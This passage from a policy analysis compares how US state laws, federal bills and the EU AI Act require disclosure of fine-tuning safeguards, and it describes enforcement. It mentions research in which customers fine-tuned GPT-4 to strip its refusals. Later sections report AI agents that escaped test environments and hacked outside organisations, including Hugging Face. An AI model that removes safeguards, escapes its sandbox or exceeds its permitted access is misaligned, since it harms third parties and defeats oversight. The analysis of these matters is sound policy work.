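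Losing the distillation rule probably mattered more for fine-tuning. Suppose a vendor spends $8 million on compute to distil its largest model into a cheaper one, using 5 × 10^24 operations, and lets customers fine-tune only the cheaper one. The original law would have covered that model. Under California's definition, the model is at one-twentieth of the compute threshold, so the vendor doesn't have to disclose anything about it.

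According to the law firm Davis Polk, large frontier developers must publish and follow a framework for managing risk, and the law also requires developers to report safety incidents and file disclosures with the state. Only the framework is likely to describe a fine-tuning safeguard, and as in California, it could do so in general terms.

The law does not cover hosts that have not trained a frontier model. Customers who fine-tune models should also fall outside it if courts read the borrowed compute rule as counting only a company's own compute.

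New York's amended act gives the state's Department of Financial Services broad power to make rules, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) points out. The department could arguably use that power to ask developers how their mitigations hold up when customers can modify the model. California's law is weaker on this point because the state's Department of Technology can only recommend such changes to the Legislature.

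California and New York may not be the only states with relevant laws. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) already counted three state laws on frontier developers in June 2026.

### AB 2013 covers tuning customers, but asks about data

California's AB 2013, in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI systems to post information about their training data on their websites. It applies to systems that are "publicly available to Californians for use", whether free or paid. Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026), a legal guide, quotes a court describing the main document developers must post as a high-level summary of the datasets, covering at least twelve topics.

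Unlike SB 53, the law has no compute or revenue threshold. Its definition of "developer" includes someone who substantially modifies a system for public use. A substantial modification is a new version or update that materially changes the system's functionality or performance, and the definition expressly includes the results of retraining or fine-tuning.

A small company can therefore have duties under AB 2013 that it would not have under SB 53 or the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. For example, a startup might tune a vendor's model on 10 million tokens of Spanish lessons and launch a tutoring chatbot in California. If the tuning makes the chatbot materially better at teaching Spanish, the startup has to post a summary of the lessons it used before the launch, however little compute the tuning took.

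The startup probably doesn't have to describe the data used to train the original model, because AB 2013 covers data used "by the developer" to train the system, and the startup used only the lessons. The EU has a similar rule that a modifier documents only its own modification, though AB 2013 doesn't state the limit as directly.

Whether the law covers the firm that tunes a model on its own contracts depends on who uses the model. If only the firm's lawyers do, the model isn't available to the public. It is less clear whether the law covers a company like DraftWise, which sells a drafting tool to law firms. Any law firm can presumably buy the tool, which suggests it is publicly available, but a tool sold only under negotiated contracts to a few businesses might not be.

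Most of the twelve topics have nothing to do with safety. They include who owns the datasets, how many data points they contain, whether they include copyrighted material or personal information, and when the developer collected them. Two come closer to fine-tuning safeguards:

- **Cleaning and processing.** The developer must state whether it cleaned, processed or otherwise modified the datasets, and for what purpose. A customer that removed abusive messages from its support logs before tuning would have to mention it.
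- **Synthetic data.** The developer must state whether it used synthetic data generation. If a vendor mixes machine-written safety examples into a customer's training run, this topic might cover them, but the customer may not know they are there.

A vendor's screen that accepts or rejects a whole file does not change the dataset, so it is unlikely to count as cleaning. The statute also does not require disclosures about testing the tuned model or monitoring its use.

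The vendor has to document its own training data, and again before releasing a substantial modification. If it retrained its model to make refusals harder to remove, it might have to include the new examples in the documentation. Opening a tuning service without retraining the model would not require new documentation. Neither would a tuned version that one customer uses privately, because it is not available to the public.

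A host is normally in a similar position for models it tunes at a customer's request. If it tunes an open-weight model on its own initiative and offers the result in its catalogue to everyone, it has modified a system for public use and must describe the data it used.

### The challenge to AB 2013

xAI sued California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, in late 2025 to stop the state from enforcing AB 2013. It relies on the First, Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments, according to IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026). On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continues, as PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) reported. The law therefore stayed in force, but the judge did not decide that it was constitutional. He held only that xAI had not shown it was likely to win, a distinction that Jones Walker's *When Courts Become the Regulator*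 (2026) stresses.

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states. Supporters of the law filed briefs on 22 July, including the Knight Institute in *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), which argued that the public needs more insight into how companies build and operate these systems. In July, CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), a page by an advocacy group that backs the law, expected a ruling before the end of the year.

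The case is about data, but it could also affect the disclosure of fine-tuning safeguards. Lawfare points out that a law requiring companies to publish information raises First Amendment questions, and that the outcome can depend on how strictly a court examines the law. If the Ninth Circuit chose a strict standard, companies could try the same First Amendment argument against the frameworks SB 53 requires.

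A ruling based on trade secrets would probably matter less. According to CAIDP, xAI claims that data it obtained from others is now protected as a trade secret. California could defend SB 53 even if it lost on this point, because SB 53 lets developers redact trade secrets, while AB 2013 has no exception for them. A state that wanted to require details of data screening would be wise to include an exception like SB 53's.

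### AB 853 and platforms that offer models for download

California's AB 853, which Governor Newsom signed in October 2025, has limited relevance to hosts because it amends the state's AI Transparency Act. That act is mainly about marking AI-made images, video and audio so that people can tell where they came from.

From 1 January 2027, AB 853 applies to websites and apps that let Californians download the source code or weights of a generative AI system. These platforms must not knowingly offer a system that fails to put the required marks on its output. The law clearly covers a public repository like Hugging Face, but it applies less clearly to Together AI, where customers privately download the models they have trained.

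The platform has to keep certain systems off its site, but it doesn't have to publish how it checks them. A model that marks its images correctly may also no longer refuse any requests. The rule should have little practical effect on a host that tunes only text models, because the marks are for images, video and audio.

The underlying act does contain one duty that resembles a fine-tuning safeguard. If a company makes a generative system with more than a million monthly users and licenses it to another company, the contract must require the licensee to keep the system's ability to add a hidden mark to its output. The maker must revoke the licence within 96 hours of learning that the licensee has removed that ability. An image-model vendor that sells tuning may therefore have to forbid its customers from using it to remove the marking. The customer would see the ban in its contract, but the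 act doesn't require the vendor to explain how it detects violations.

### Colorado's rule on substantial modification

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 would have imposed duties on anyone who intentionally and substantially modified a high-risk AI system, but it never took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB26-189, on 14 May 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The replacement takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a pending lawsuit by xAI delays it.

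The new law keeps a narrower form of the old rule. It covers automated tools that "materially influence" consequential decisions about consumers. Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* quotes the law's definition of a developer, which includes anyone who "intentionally and substantially modifies" a tool so that it becomes covered.

This ground applies when a tool "becomes a covered" one, so it matters whether the tool was covered before tuning. A company that tunes a general-purpose model to score job applicants, and sells the result to employers, has arguably turned an uncovered tool into a covered one, which would make it a developer. The staffing agency in the earlier example tuned software that was already covered because it ranked CVs. The agency is therefore probably not a developer on this ground, even if tuning on its records made the rankings worse. Under the EU's rule for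 high-risk systems, the same tuning could make the agency the provider.

The definition also covers tools that someone has advertised, configured or contracted for use in a covered system. This part might apply to a host that contracts to tune a hiring model, though a self-service host that never learns what its customers are building has a better case that it isn't covered.

The developer must give its documents to deployers, the businesses that use the tool, but not to the public. The documents must include known harmful uses, the categories of training data, known limitations, and instructions for monitoring and human review, according to Baker Botts' *Colorado Repeals and Replaces AI Act*. A developer that knows tuning has weakened the model's safety behaviour should arguably list that as a limitation, at least where it affects the decisions the tool is meant for. The documents must protect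 trade secrets, so the developer could probably withhold exact test thresholds.

Developers must also tell deployers about substantial modifications and about changes that affect the tool's risk mitigation, as Lowenstein Sandler explains. A developer that stopped safety-testing retuned versions might have to send a notice. This duty comes closer to covering a safeguard than anything in AB 2013, but it applies only if the tool influences consequential decisions, so it would not cover a model that drafts contracts or writes advertisements.

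A company that fine-tunes a model for its own hiring and supplies it to nobody else is both developer and deployer. The duty to give documents to deployers then achieves very little, because the only recipient would be the company itself.

### A federal bill that names fine-tuning

Congress has not passed a law on frontier models. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious proposals on frontier AI as of 4 December: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act.

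The July version of the first bill, published as the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), deals with fine-tuning services more directly than any of the laws above. It would require a developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a frontier model that is new or includes a "substantial modification". The bill defines this as a significant change in how a model is deployed that makes an assessment of catastrophic risk necessary. Its examples include "enabling a new fine-tuning capability" and releasing the model's weights.

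This would settle a question that SB 53 leaves open, whether a vendor needs a new report when it opens an existing model to tuning:

| Event | New report under SB 53? | New report under the July FRONTIER Act? |
|---|---|---|
| A vendor opens tuning without changing the weights | Probably not | Yes, if the change calls for a catastrophic-risk assessment |
| A vendor retrains its model but changes nothing about access | If the modification is substantial | Unclear, because the definition is about deployment |
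| A developer publishes the weights of a model it had kept closed | Probably not, if the weights are unchanged | Yes, on the same condition as for tuning |
| A customer tunes the model on its own contracts | Probably not | Probably not |

The report would have to describe the modification, any restrictions on the model, each catastrophic-risk assessment and its results, and other steps taken under the developer's framework. As under SB 53, a large vendor would most naturally list a data screen among those other steps. Smaller frontier developers don't have to write a framework, so they might have no such assessments or steps to report.

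The bill's definition of a large developer is also better targeted than California's. To qualify, a company would need more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI-related development spending over the previous 36 months. The supermarket chain in the earlier example would not meet the spending requirement, however high its sales.

The public might still learn little about the safeguards. The July text lets a developer redact information to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity and its "risk-prevention mechanisms", a term that fairly describes a screen for harmful training files. But the developer would have to send the unredacted version to an Under Secretary of Commerce, whereas SB 53 only requires the developer to keep it.

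Two other provisions could have exposed more to the government. The largest developers, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over 36 months, would have to hire a licensed verifier. The verifier would have access to their systems and report to the Under Secretary at least every six months on whether their mitigations were adequate. It could test the fine-tuning service with harmful files and include the results in its reports.

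Developers would also have 72 hours to report any unauthorised modification of a frontier model's weights, even if nobody was hurt. California requires such a report only after a death or injury. Whether a customer's harmful tuning job counts as unauthorised modification is debatable, since tuning usually changes a copy of the weights or an adapter.

The bill has no category for hosts. A host that began offering to tune someone else's open-weight frontier model would be enabling a new fine-tuning capability in the ordinary sense. But the bill requires the report from "the frontier developer of such model", which might not know that the host exists. The sensible reading is that a developer must report on its own deployments, including its release of the weights, and the host does not have to report.

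Representative Lori Trahan has since proposed a revised FRONTIER Act. Hashim and colleagues report that Representative Jay Obernolte, who introduced the July bill, is not formally a sponsor of the new one. The fine-tuning clause helps only if it survives these revisions. Even then, the Under Secretary would write the criteria for a substantial modification and could limit the clause to tuning services that allow very extensive changes.

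### The other two federal proposals

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a developer could release an advanced model. If opening a fine-tuning service counted as a release, the vendor would presumably have to satisfy the regulator about its safeguards first. If approval covered only the model's initial release, the vendor could add fine-tuning later without new approval.

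The SAFE AI Act, from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or external deployment. In the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the bill's sponsors promise safety frameworks, incident reporting and more transparency from frontier developers. The announcement does not mention fine-tuning or hosts.

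An evaluator inside the company could examine a data screen without waiting for the company to describe it. The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, which might lead vendors to document their tuning tests to protect themselves. But according to Hashim and colleagues, most of its measures would start only after 18 months, so even if Congress passed it in early 2027, most of it would not apply until the second half of 2028.

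The executive branch is moving faster. Hashim and colleagues also report that a White House body called the SI Force gave frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire outside safety auditors. An auditor might well examine a fine-tuning service, but hiring one does not by itself give the public or customers any information about the service.

### Can Washington override the state laws?

Congress can pre-empt state laws, either by replacing them with a federal rule or by blocking them, but an executive order can't do that on its own. President Trump's order of 11 December 2025 tells federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that get in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). SB 53 and the RAISE Act remain valid unless a court or Congress decides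 otherwise.

Political pressure can change state laws even without federal pre-emption. *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (Levi and Ghaemmaghami, 2026) reports that Colorado narrowed its law in response to complaints from the federal government and industry.

Proposals in Congress became less restrictive of state laws during 2026, though not steadily. In June, Obernolte and Trahan's draft Great American AI Act proposed pre-empting state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). DLA Piper thought the draft's wording could override the state laws on frontier developers.

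The draft offered some federal rules in exchange, with definitions close to those in SB 53 and the RAISE Act. But Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that it would have covered only frontier developers with more than $50 million in revenue. A smaller vendor that let customers tune a frontier model might no longer have had even the basic duty to publish restrictions on use.

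The July FRONTIER Act, which grew out of that draft, was more limited. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supported the bill, it would have overridden new state laws on outside audits, incident reporting and risk disclosures for frontier models, but generally left states free to regulate how people deploy and use AI. If that description is right, the bill might have stopped California from extending SB 53 to smaller models, as AB 1 now proposes. Colorado's law, which is about how businesses use automated tools, would have been much less likely to be overridden.

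Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that a Senate draft in September would again have overridden state AI laws, while giving the federal government power to block unsafe models. By December, according to Hashim and colleagues, none of the three current bills would pre-empt stronger state laws, and Jacobs describes the SAFE AI Act as "a floor – not a ceiling". A vendor therefore has little reason to delay preparing for New York's January start date in the hope that Congress will cancel it.

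### The laws applied to a vendor, a host and a customer

In the table, the host is a company that tunes other developers' models to order and has not trained a frontier model itself. AB 2013 is already in force. The RAISE Act, AB 853's rule for download platforms and Colorado's law all start on 1 January 2027, though Colorado's date is subject to xAI's challenge there.

| Law or bill | Closed-model vendor | Host | Tuning customer | Who receives the information? | Is a tuning safeguard included? |
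|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York's RAISE Act | Covered if it has trained a frontier model, with most duties for large developers | Not covered | Not covered, on the better reading | The public and the state | By implication, in a large developer's framework |
| California's AB 2013 | Must describe its own training data if its system is public | Only for models it modifies itself and offers to the public | Must describe its tuning data if it releases a materially changed system to the public | The public | No, apart from cleaning of the data |
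| California's AB 853 and the AI Transparency Act | May have to forbid customers from removing hidden marks | Possibly covered if it offers models for download | May have to preserve the marks under its contract | Nobody receives an account of safeguards | Only the ban on removing marks |
| Colorado's SB26-189 | Covered if it supplies a tool for consequential decisions | Possibly covered if it contracts to tune such a tool | Covered if its tuning turns a model into such a tool | Businesses that use the tool | Possibly, through known limitations and notices about risk mitigation |
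| FRONTIER Act, July version (not law) | Must report when it opens a frontier model to tuning, if that calls for a risk assessment | Not covered | Probably not covered | The public, with an unredacted copy for the Under Secretary | By implication, among the steps a large developer takes under its framework |

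## What have companies published under these laws, and how are the laws enforced?

Anthropic and OpenAI have each published a framework to comply with California's SB 53, and OpenAI's framework also covers the EU Code of Practice. SB 53 and the Code are about catastrophic or systemic risk, so any account of fine-tuning safeguards would be part of a company's wider description of how it reduces those risks.

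Regulators in the EU and California are both pursuing AI developers, but their main cases concern AI agents that escaped from tests and attacked other organisations' computers, not fine-tuning by customers. The cases still show what regulators can demand and how much a company risks by refusing.

### Frameworks and system cards

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect. The framework describes how the company assesses and manages catastrophic risks, protects its model weights and responds to safety incidents. Anthropic also has a Responsible Scaling Policy, which it calls voluntary and which can exceed or differ from the legal requirements.

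OpenAI made a similar division in May 2026. Its older Preparedness Framework sets out how the company manages the most serious risks, including practices that no law requires. The *Frontier Governance Framework* applies parts of that approach to OpenAI's duties under SB 53 and the Code.

| Document | Purpose | Does SB 53 require the company to follow it? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework | Compliance with SB 53 and other legal requirements | Yes |
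| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Voluntary safety policy | Not as its SB 53 framework |
| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | Compliance with SB 53 and the EU Code | Yes |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | The company's main internal approach to serious risks | Only the parts that the other framework adopts |

Customers should therefore check which document contains a commitment on fine-tuning. A promise to screen every training file binds a large developer if it appears in the developer's SB 53 framework. If the promise is only in a voluntary policy, the company can change its practice more freely, as long as it does not mislead the public about it.

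OpenAI organises its framework around the Code's four main systemic risks. The table of contents has no heading for fine-tuning, so any description of fine-tuning safeguards would belong under "Safety mitigations". Other sections cover incidents, security, reports on individual models and advice from outside experts.

If a large developer uses one document for both regimes, the public could see more than under the Code alone, because SB 53 requires the developer to publish its whole framework and not just a summary. A company that describes its defences against fine-tuning attacks in a joint framework must publish that description unless it has grounds to redact it. The company could avoid publishing the description by including it only in a fuller version for the AI Office.

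Developers also publish system cards for individual models, which can also serve as SB 53 transparency reports, as the law firm ZwillGen notes. These cards are of limited use for fine-tuning, because developers write them for new models but often offer tuning on older ones. The GPT-4.1 family and Claude 3 Haiku, for example, were on sale before 2026, so their developers would need to publish an SB 53 report only if the models exceed the law's compute threshold and are substantially modified.

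Other developers also wrote voluntary safety policies. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, found thresholds for dangerous capabilities in nine of them, including those of Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. As the examples of Anthropic and OpenAI show, a company's voluntary policy is not necessarily the document the law requires it to follow.

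### A template that draws on both laws

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows what a single framework covering both the Code and SB 53 could look like. METR wrote it from the perspective of an imaginary developer. The August 2025 version was based mainly on the Code, and METR added material from SB 53 in November. A key shows which passages come from the Code or the AI Act, which come from SB 53, and which METR added itself.

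The Code requires signatories to describe in their Frameworks, at a high level, their measures for assessing and mitigating systemic risk. METR interprets this as including how they will comply with Commitments 2 to 6. Commitment 5 requires mitigations to withstand fine-tuning attacks, so on METR's interpretation signatories should explain in their Frameworks, at least in general terms, how they meet that requirement. This is a stronger argument for disclosure than anything in SB 53.

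METR's treatment of cyberattacks shows how specific a commitment can be. One of its example risk tiers begins when a model succeeds half the time at hacking challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours. Before making such a model available to outsiders, the developer must verify the identity of any user who wants its advanced hacking capabilities. A vendor could easily require the same check before anyone fine-tunes the model.

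In the template, the imaginary developer also runs lighter evaluations at set points, such as after each phase of post-training and before it gives the model new tools. It repeats the full risk assessment whenever the model's capabilities, tendencies, configuration or affordances change materially. Opening a fine-tuning service probably changes the affordances, so a vendor that adopted this wording would have to reassess the model even if it did not change the weights. SB 53 and the Code both leave partly open whether opening such a service requires reassessment.

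METR does not recommend the template as good practice. It warns that the template may not fully comply with either regime and that the example mitigations may be too weak for their risk tiers. Developers can choose other tiers and safeguards, so an actual framework could follow the same outline but be much vaguer about fine-tuning.

### OpenAI's missing risk tiers

A dispute over OpenAI's recent models shows how outsiders can use a published framework. In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI commits to assessing each new model for cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and to assign it a tier from one to three in each category. The tier determines which mitigations the company must apply.

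The Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, compared this commitment with the system cards OpenAI published afterwards. It found no tiers in the cards for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*. The group alleges that OpenAI broke SB 53 at least three times this year.

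OpenAI says it is confident it complies. It published evaluations of these models under its Preparedness Framework and rated Astra "critical", the highest level, for cybersecurity. But the Midas Project points out that the Preparedness Framework has no assessment for loss of control, which is one of the four categories in the other document.

The allegation about loss of control seems the stronger part of the complaint. SB 53 requires a published summary of catastrophic-risk assessments, and loss of control is one of the risks the law covers. A system card that omitted this risk entirely would be hard to defend, at least if the risk was material for the model. The allegation about the tiers seems weaker because OpenAI might have assigned them internally without publishing them, and whether that satisfies its framework depends on what OpenAI committed to publish.

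An earlier allegation, in February, concerned the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model OpenAI had rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. The company again said it had complied with the law (Fortune, 2026).

The same method would work for fine-tuning only if a developer had made a specific commitment. If OpenAI had promised to test every frontier model that can be fine-tuned against harmful training files and publish the result, a reader could look for it in the system card. But nobody can show from a system card that a company has broken a promise to apply "appropriate safeguards".

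### The AI Office's powers

The European Commission enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models through the AI Office. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) lists powers to obtain information, evaluate models, require changes and impose fines. The Commission can also restrict a model's access to the EU market, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

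Each of these powers could apply to a closed-model vendor's tuning service:

| Power | Possible use on a tuning service |
|---|---|
| Request documents and information | Ask how many harmful files got past the data screen in testing |
| Obtain access to a model and evaluate it | Have experts try to remove the model's refusals by tuning it, if the access includes tuning |
| Require corrective or risk-reducing measures | Make the vendor strengthen its screen or test tuned models before deployment |
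| Restrict access to the market | Stop the vendor offering the model in the EU |
| Impose a fine | Penalise a breach of the Act, or a refusal to supply information |

These powers apply to model providers, so the AI Office could not normally use them against a company that only hosts fine-tuning of other companies' models.

The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage is higher for turnover above €500 million, so a vendor with €10 billion in turnover could be fined up to €300 million. A vendor can also be fined for refusing an information request, so it can't protect itself by withholding poor test results from the Office.

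A separate regulation, which entered into force on 10 August 2026, sets out the procedure for evaluations and fines. It covers how providers must give access to a model, how the Commission selects independent experts, and how a company can inspect the file and answer preliminary findings. It also protects confidential information, according to Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. A company that disputes the AI Office's view of its tuning safeguards could therefore respond before any fine, but the public might never see the technical details.

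### Dialogue first

The AI Office has relied mainly on technical discussions with companies about compliance since 2025 and expects these to intensify after August 2026, according to CADE, which cites the Commission's FAQ. It plans to use its formal powers when voluntary discussions are not enough.

The Office was especially lenient toward signatories of the Code in the first year. If they did not implement every commitment immediately, it treated them as acting in good faith, not as having broken their commitments. The European Commission ended this leniency on 2 August 2026, so a signatory that still has no tests against fine-tuning attacks can no longer rely on it.

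*AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that by 26 August the Commission had sent formal information requests to more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said in October that the requests dealt with issues such as "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used".

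Some answers may therefore describe how vendors monitor tuned models. A vendor could also mention outside tests of its tuning service when answering about external evaluation. But unless the Office asked about tuned models directly, a vendor could answer a question about monitoring by describing only its ordinary chat and API services.

The Office's capacity may limit how often it asks such detailed questions. The EU added a 38-person enforcement team at the end of July. The think tank Pour Demain found the Office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* With a small team and dozens of providers to supervise, the Office will probably prioritize serious incidents over the less visible effects of tuning.

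Businesses and employees can report problems to the AI Office. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* describes a channel for companies that build AI systems on general-purpose models to report the model's provider. A firm like DraftWise could use it if a vendor refused to supply the documentation that the Act requires. There is also a secure tool for whistleblowers, which a vendor's engineer could use to report that a data screen the vendor had described to the Office had never been switched on.

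### The cases against OpenAI and Anthropic

In December 2026 the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic but had not opened them. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that proceedings could begin that month or in January. The Commission's spokesperson confirmed only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies.

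The cases concern OpenAI agents that escaped from a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model that gained access to three outside organisations during tests. Fine-tuning is not at issue in either case. The Commission asked how many such incidents had occurred, how many affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments. Both companies had answered two rounds of questions by 24 November, according to the Taiwanese news report *彭博：AI測試駭入外部 歐盟擬正式查兩家* (黃, 2026). The Commission has not found either company in breach.

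These events fit the AI Office's stated approach. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that both companies first handed over documents voluntarily and that the Office sent formal requests after judging those documents insufficient. A vendor that answered an informal question about its tuning safeguards with only a general policy could expect a formal request too.

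The main legal dispute is about the Act's exemption for research, testing and development. Barry Scannell, a partner at the Irish law firm William Fry, argues that the Act clearly does not apply to those activities. An unnamed Commission official told Euronews that the Act can apply once a model escapes from a test and affects the EU market. The official said this had happened because Hugging Face serves European customers. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could also count as a failure of risk assessment.

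A vendor that sells fine-tuning in the EU would find it much harder to claim the exemption, because its customers are tuning a model that is already on the market. It might still claim the exemption for experiments with a tuning service it had not yet launched. If the Commission succeeds in treating an incident as a failed risk assessment, it could make the same argument against a vendor that let customers tune a powerful model without considering that they might remove its refusals.

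### Penalties and lawsuits in California

SB 53 allows civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only the Attorney General can sue for them, and only large frontier developers are liable. They can be penalised for failing to publish a required document, making a prohibited false statement, failing to report an incident or breaking their own framework. A smaller frontier developer that omits its restrictions on tuning from a transparency report breaks the law but faces no civil penalty under it.

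The maximum penalty is small compared with the EU's. If a court found one violation for each of the three OpenAI releases that the Midas Project criticised, the penalties could total at most $3 million.

California Attorney General Rob Bonta's office began a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident in August 2026 and served a subpoena on OpenAI in late September. The office said it was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with Californian laws (*Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, California Attorney General's Office, 2026). The state sued OpenAI on 16 November (*California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards*, ABC News, 2026).

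In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Attorney General's Office alleges that OpenAI misled customers and the public about its safeguards, tested dangerous models in a flawed environment and failed to follow its own internal policies. The state still has to prove these allegations. The complaint's cover page cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance.

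The case is about experimental models, but the theory that OpenAI misled people about its safeguards could extend to fine-tuning. Unfair competition law is not limited to frontier models or catastrophic risks. If a vendor advertised that it safety-tested every customer's tuned model but tested only some, the state could argue that the claim was misleading even if the model was too small for SB 53 to apply. It could make the same argument against a host, which SB 53 normally does not cover.

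The complaint also shows how hard it can be to get unpublished information from a company. The state says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, although the company admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If the Attorney General struggles to get details of a widely reported attack, a business customer has little chance of learning how often a data screen fails unless a contract or law entitles it to the figure.

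Private groups have also turned to unfair competition law. On 12 November the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen and two other organisations sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies. They seek an injunction, not penalties, in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). This suit also stems from the agents' attacks on outside organisations.

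For a large closed-model vendor that sells tuning of a model covered by both regimes, the consequences of different failures would be roughly these:

| Failure | In the EU | In California |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor ignores an official request for its tuning tests | A fine for the refusal itself | The Attorney General can issue a subpoena and ask a court to enforce it |
| It relies on a data screen but leaves it out of its Model Report | It can't use the Code to show compliance on that point, and a fine requires a breach of the Act | No penalty, because SB 53 does not require a Model Report |
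| It promises in its SB 53 framework to screen every file, but doesn't | Possible questions about its risk assessment | Up to $1 million per violation |
| It publishes a general framework that never mentions tuning | Usually no penalty for the published text | Hard to penalise, because SB 53 does not mention tuning safeguards |

In California, a vague framework is therefore safer for the vendor than a specific one. The EU's information requests partly correct this, since a company must answer the AI Office in detail even if its public wording is vague.

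### What an outsider can check

Anyone can check whether a large developer has published a framework, whether the framework names a fine-tuning safeguard, and whether the developer later changed the wording. Readers can also compare the framework with system cards, as the Midas Project did. If the developer redacted something, its description of the redaction may show what kind of information is missing.

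None of this shows whether a safeguard works. A reader can't tell from a framework how many harmful files a screen misses, whether the vendor applies the screen to every fine-tuning job, or whether it covers models outside the framework. The AI Office can ask for this information and California's Attorney General can subpoena it, but neither has to publish it.

A customer who fine-tunes a model can test some claims directly, as Qi and colleagues did with OpenAI's service in 2023. A similar test today could show that a particular file gets past the vendor's screening, but not how well the screening works on the thousands of files that other customers upload. The test might also violate the vendor's terms.

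At a host that tunes open-weight models, a researcher can usually still open an account, upload a test file and see whether the host blocks it. OpenAI is phasing out its tuning service and has closed it to new customers, so a researcher has to work with an existing customer to run the same test there.

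## Should the duty to disclose fall on developers, hosts or customers?

The company that runs a fine-tuning job is best placed to disclose the safeguards on it. That company is the vendor for a closed model and often a host for an open-weight model, though current law mostly does not regulate hosts. There is also a good case for requiring developers to disclose how well their models' refusals survive fine-tuning. The case for imposing duties on customers is weaker, except for those who deliberately remove safeguards.

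Williams and colleagues answer in detail the slightly different question of who should have to reduce the risks of modified models. Several of the obligations they consider would also produce disclosures. They wrote in March 2025, four months before the European Commission published its guidelines and the final Code of Practice.

### Regulating developers, modifiers or neither

Williams and colleagues assume that the EU and the UK will regulate the developers of foundation models, and worry that companies or people who modify the models could undo what those rules achieve. They cite a study in which researchers fine-tuned GPT-4 through OpenAI's API to act on harmful instructions. The attack got past an inspection of the training data and filters on the model's inputs and outputs.

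Modifiers can also make a model more capable. In other research they cite, most of the techniques tested raised benchmark scores more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

One option is to regulate the original developer, and another is to regulate the modifier. The article lists possible obligations for each:

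| Subject | Original developer | Modifier |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Test whether modifications could raise risk | Test the modified model |
| Information | Tell modifiers about the model's capabilities and limits, and which changes are off limits | Update the developer's documentation to cover the changes |
| Monitoring and reporting | Watch for prohibited tuning, then report it or cut off access | Report incidents to the regulator, the developer or both |
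| Access | Vet customers, and block or check very large modifications | Register with the regulator |
| Safeguards | Leave a safety margin for likely modifications | Add new safeguards if the old ones have changed |

Regulating developers keeps the number of regulated companies small and builds on what many of them already do. But the regulator could not then act directly against a dangerous modification, and a developer might set up a subsidiary to do tuning that the parent is forbidden to do. Regulating modifiers would close those gaps, and well-meaning firms would know what to do. It would also bring in a very large and varied group, many of whom can't see enough of the underlying model to find out what they have changed.

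The third option is to add no regulation and rely on voluntary guidance and tort law, under which people can sue those who carelessly harm them. This is cheaper and can deal with risks that nobody foresaw. But courts usually act only after someone has been harmed, and an injured person may struggle to prove what a developer or modifier did wrong.

### Comparisons with medicines, aircraft and explosives

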